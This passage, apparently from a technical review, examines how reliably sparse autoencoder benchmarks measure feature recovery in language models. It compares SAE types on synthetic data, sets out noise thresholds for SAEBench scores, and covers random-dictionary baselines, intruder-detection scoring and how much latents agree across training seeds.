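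The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the language model has features. They measure recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that maximise total cosine similarity, and averages that similarity over the pairs. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its most similar feature and combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

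No SAE came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but their reconstructions were poor. Logistic regression probes trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information was available in the activations. The SAEs scored lower because they failed to extract some of it, not because the scoring method was flawed.

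Part of that failure comes from the SAE's limited width. With one latent for every four features, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as the problem that better SAEs should solve, since they expect SAEs trained on real models to have too few latents as well.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but recovered the known features poorly. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would therefore have selected the wrong one. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell, because its more flexible encoder exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

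Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on this dataset. They measured the average cosine between true features and their closest latents:

| SAE | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
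| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Random directions would score roughly 0.13 to 0.15, so even the worst of these SAEs learned something. TopK again did best. Matryoshka came last, although it came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments on the same dataset. The two teams measured recovery differently and used different training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted their Matryoshka training to reduce the number of latents that are almost never active. Also, neither L0 in the table matches the true value of 34. A reversal this large suggests that a poor result may reflect an SAE's training as much as its type.

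### How much the benchmark scores vary

Researchers can't calculate MCC or F1 for a real language model, so they rely on the indirect scores in *SAEBench*. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin asked how much those scores vary by chance, whether they track true recovery on synthetic data, and whether they improve as an SAE trains.

To measure chance variation, he scored the same Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds. From the standard deviation of those scores, s, he calculated that two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The threshold would be 2.77 × s if the standard deviation were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate.

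To compare the scores with true recovery, he trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench and computed the rank correlation between each score and MCC. To see how the scores change with training, he tracked four SAEs on Gemma over 1.5 billion tokens. The table also includes spurious correlation removal (SCR), which trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

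| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with MCC | As training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.70 | Rises |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.016 | Needs real text | Rises |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.004 | Needs a real model | Rises |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 10 latents | 0.039 | −0.03 | Rises |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 | Falls |
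| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 | Falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 | Falls |

TPP and SCR fail several of these checks. With 10 latents, TPP's average score on the Gemma SAE was 0.025, which is smaller than the difference needed to separate two SAEs. With 500 latents, it correlated with MCC, but the correlation was even higher, at 0.71, when the test used features that the SAE had no room to represent. SCR with 10 latents ranked a dictionary built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Its correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the synthetic data. He recommends against using either test, so the strong results that PCA may have achieved on TPP should count for little.

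Sparse probing tracked recovery much better, but with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It is therefore more useful for identifying a bad dictionary than for distinguishing a good one from a very good one. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect a difference of 0.004 with one latent.

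On probing with one latent, the best frozen baseline scored 0.029 below the trained SAE. This gap is smaller than the threshold of 0.035, so a single run of each could not establish a real difference. The two SAEs may still differ in quality, because a real difference of this size would often go undetected.

Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which helps, but scoring noise is only part of the variation. The scores of their trained SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.026 on this test, about three times what Chanin found when scoring one SAE repeatedly. For causal editing, the standard deviation was 0.049 across trained SAEs and 0.001 for repeated scoring. A precise score for one SAE may therefore be a poor guide to how well its training method usually works.

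For auto-interpretability, the threshold also depends on the number of latents sampled. The threshold of 0.016 is for a sample of 1,000. With 200 latents, the number that Korznikov and colleagues sampled, Chanin's standard deviation was 0.010, which implies a threshold of about 0.04. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is below that. The two studies used different versions of the test, so the comparison is approximate.

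Small differences between similar SAEs are even harder to establish. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The differences between variants were clearly larger than chance on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed.

### An SAE with nothing learned

The noise is small enough that the scores can still detect a completely random SAE. Chanin took a public Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents and made two damaged copies. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so that each latent still activated on the same inputs but wrote another latent's direction. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random numbers and set a threshold that kept L0 at about 125, as in the original.

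| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder had no measurable effect on probing or auto-interpretability scores, as expected, since neither uses the decoder. RAVEL and SCR scores fell sharply. Chanin counts TPP as detecting the damage too, but the TPP score with the original decoder was 0.046 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which makes this conclusion doubtful.

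The random SAE scored well below the original on probing, auto-interpretability and causal editing, by much more than the noise, so these scores can measure learning. The frozen baselines come closer to trained SAEs because training still fits half of each one. But on probing, the random SAE still achieved about two thirds of the original's improvement over chance. A reader who saw only its score of 0.744 might conclude that it had learned some meaningful concepts.

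### Scoring latents without descriptions

Another source of error in auto-interpretability is that a poor description can lower a latent's score, as the Procter & Gamble latent showed. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid this by leaving descriptions out. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, whether or not anyone can put the difference into words.

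In their main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five short passages. Four activate the latent being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other latents. The active tokens are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. The judge has to identify the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of a latent's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The researchers were the only human judges, which is a weakness, although two of them agreed closely on a set of 40 latents.

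They also tried a method that needs less compute, example embedding scoring, in which a small model turns each passage into a vector. The score measures whether a new activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. After some extra training of the embedding model, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human intruder detection, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection. The frozen baselines' auto-interpretability scores come from a detection test, so latents that score alike on it might differ more clearly to a human judge.

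Paulo and Belrose did not test a random dictionary or a random network, so nobody knows whether their methods would distinguish either from its trained counterpart. Trivial latents remain a problem even without the description. If a latent is active only on "trainers", that word will be marked in four passages and a different one in the intruder, so the task is very easy. As with detection, choosing intruders that contain the same word, and in this case marking it, would make the judge rely on context.

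### Agreement between seeds

Researchers can also test an SAE without labels, descriptions or known features by training it twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and counting how many latents in one dictionary have a close match in the other. If SAEs find directions that are really in the activations, the two runs should share many of them.

A random dictionary should score zero on this test. An MLP block's output in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions. For a given direction in one random dictionary, the closest of 131,072 directions in another typically has a cosine of only about 0.07, which is below any reasonable threshold for a match. A dictionary therefore can't do well on this test just by being large, although it can on sparse probing.

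The test should also expose the Soft-Frozen Decoder, because the learned part of each of its directions has a length of at most 0.6. If the learned parts of two latents from different seeds both reach this length and point towards the same feature, they add only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the cosine between the latents, and the random parts add almost nothing. Two such SAEs could edit a concept equally well and still have few latents in common.

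Fully trained SAEs do better than this. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several types of SAE. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete or universal list of the features a model uses.

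TopK SAEs depended more on the random seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. This is hard to reconcile with TopK's near-perfect recovery on synthetic data, since two SAEs that each recover 99.9% of the same features must agree almost completely. The conflict is further evidence that the synthetic data, in which all features are equally frequent, does not resemble a language model's activations.

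The 70% of latents without a match are not necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

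Together, however, the unstable latents described structure that did reappear. If a network uses a whole plane of directions rather than two separate features, one SAE might place its latents at 0 and 90 degrees in that plane and another at 45 and 135 degrees. The closest latents from the two SAEs would have a cosine of only 0.71, although both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed in a synthetic model that SAEs can recover such a subspace reliably while dividing it differently with every seed.

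Comparing subspaces instead of single latents would give an SAE credit for this, but that comparison would need its own random baseline. In a D-dimensional space, a random k-dimensional subspace contains on average a fraction k/D of any direction's squared length. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 20 random directions would capture less than 1% of the squared length, while 1,000 would capture 43%.

Agreement between seeds also can't show that a latent reflects something the network learned. Two SAEs trained on the same random network would probably both find a latent for "trainers", because the word appears in the data for both. Matching across seeds can rule out a random dictionary, but a comparison with a random network is still needed.
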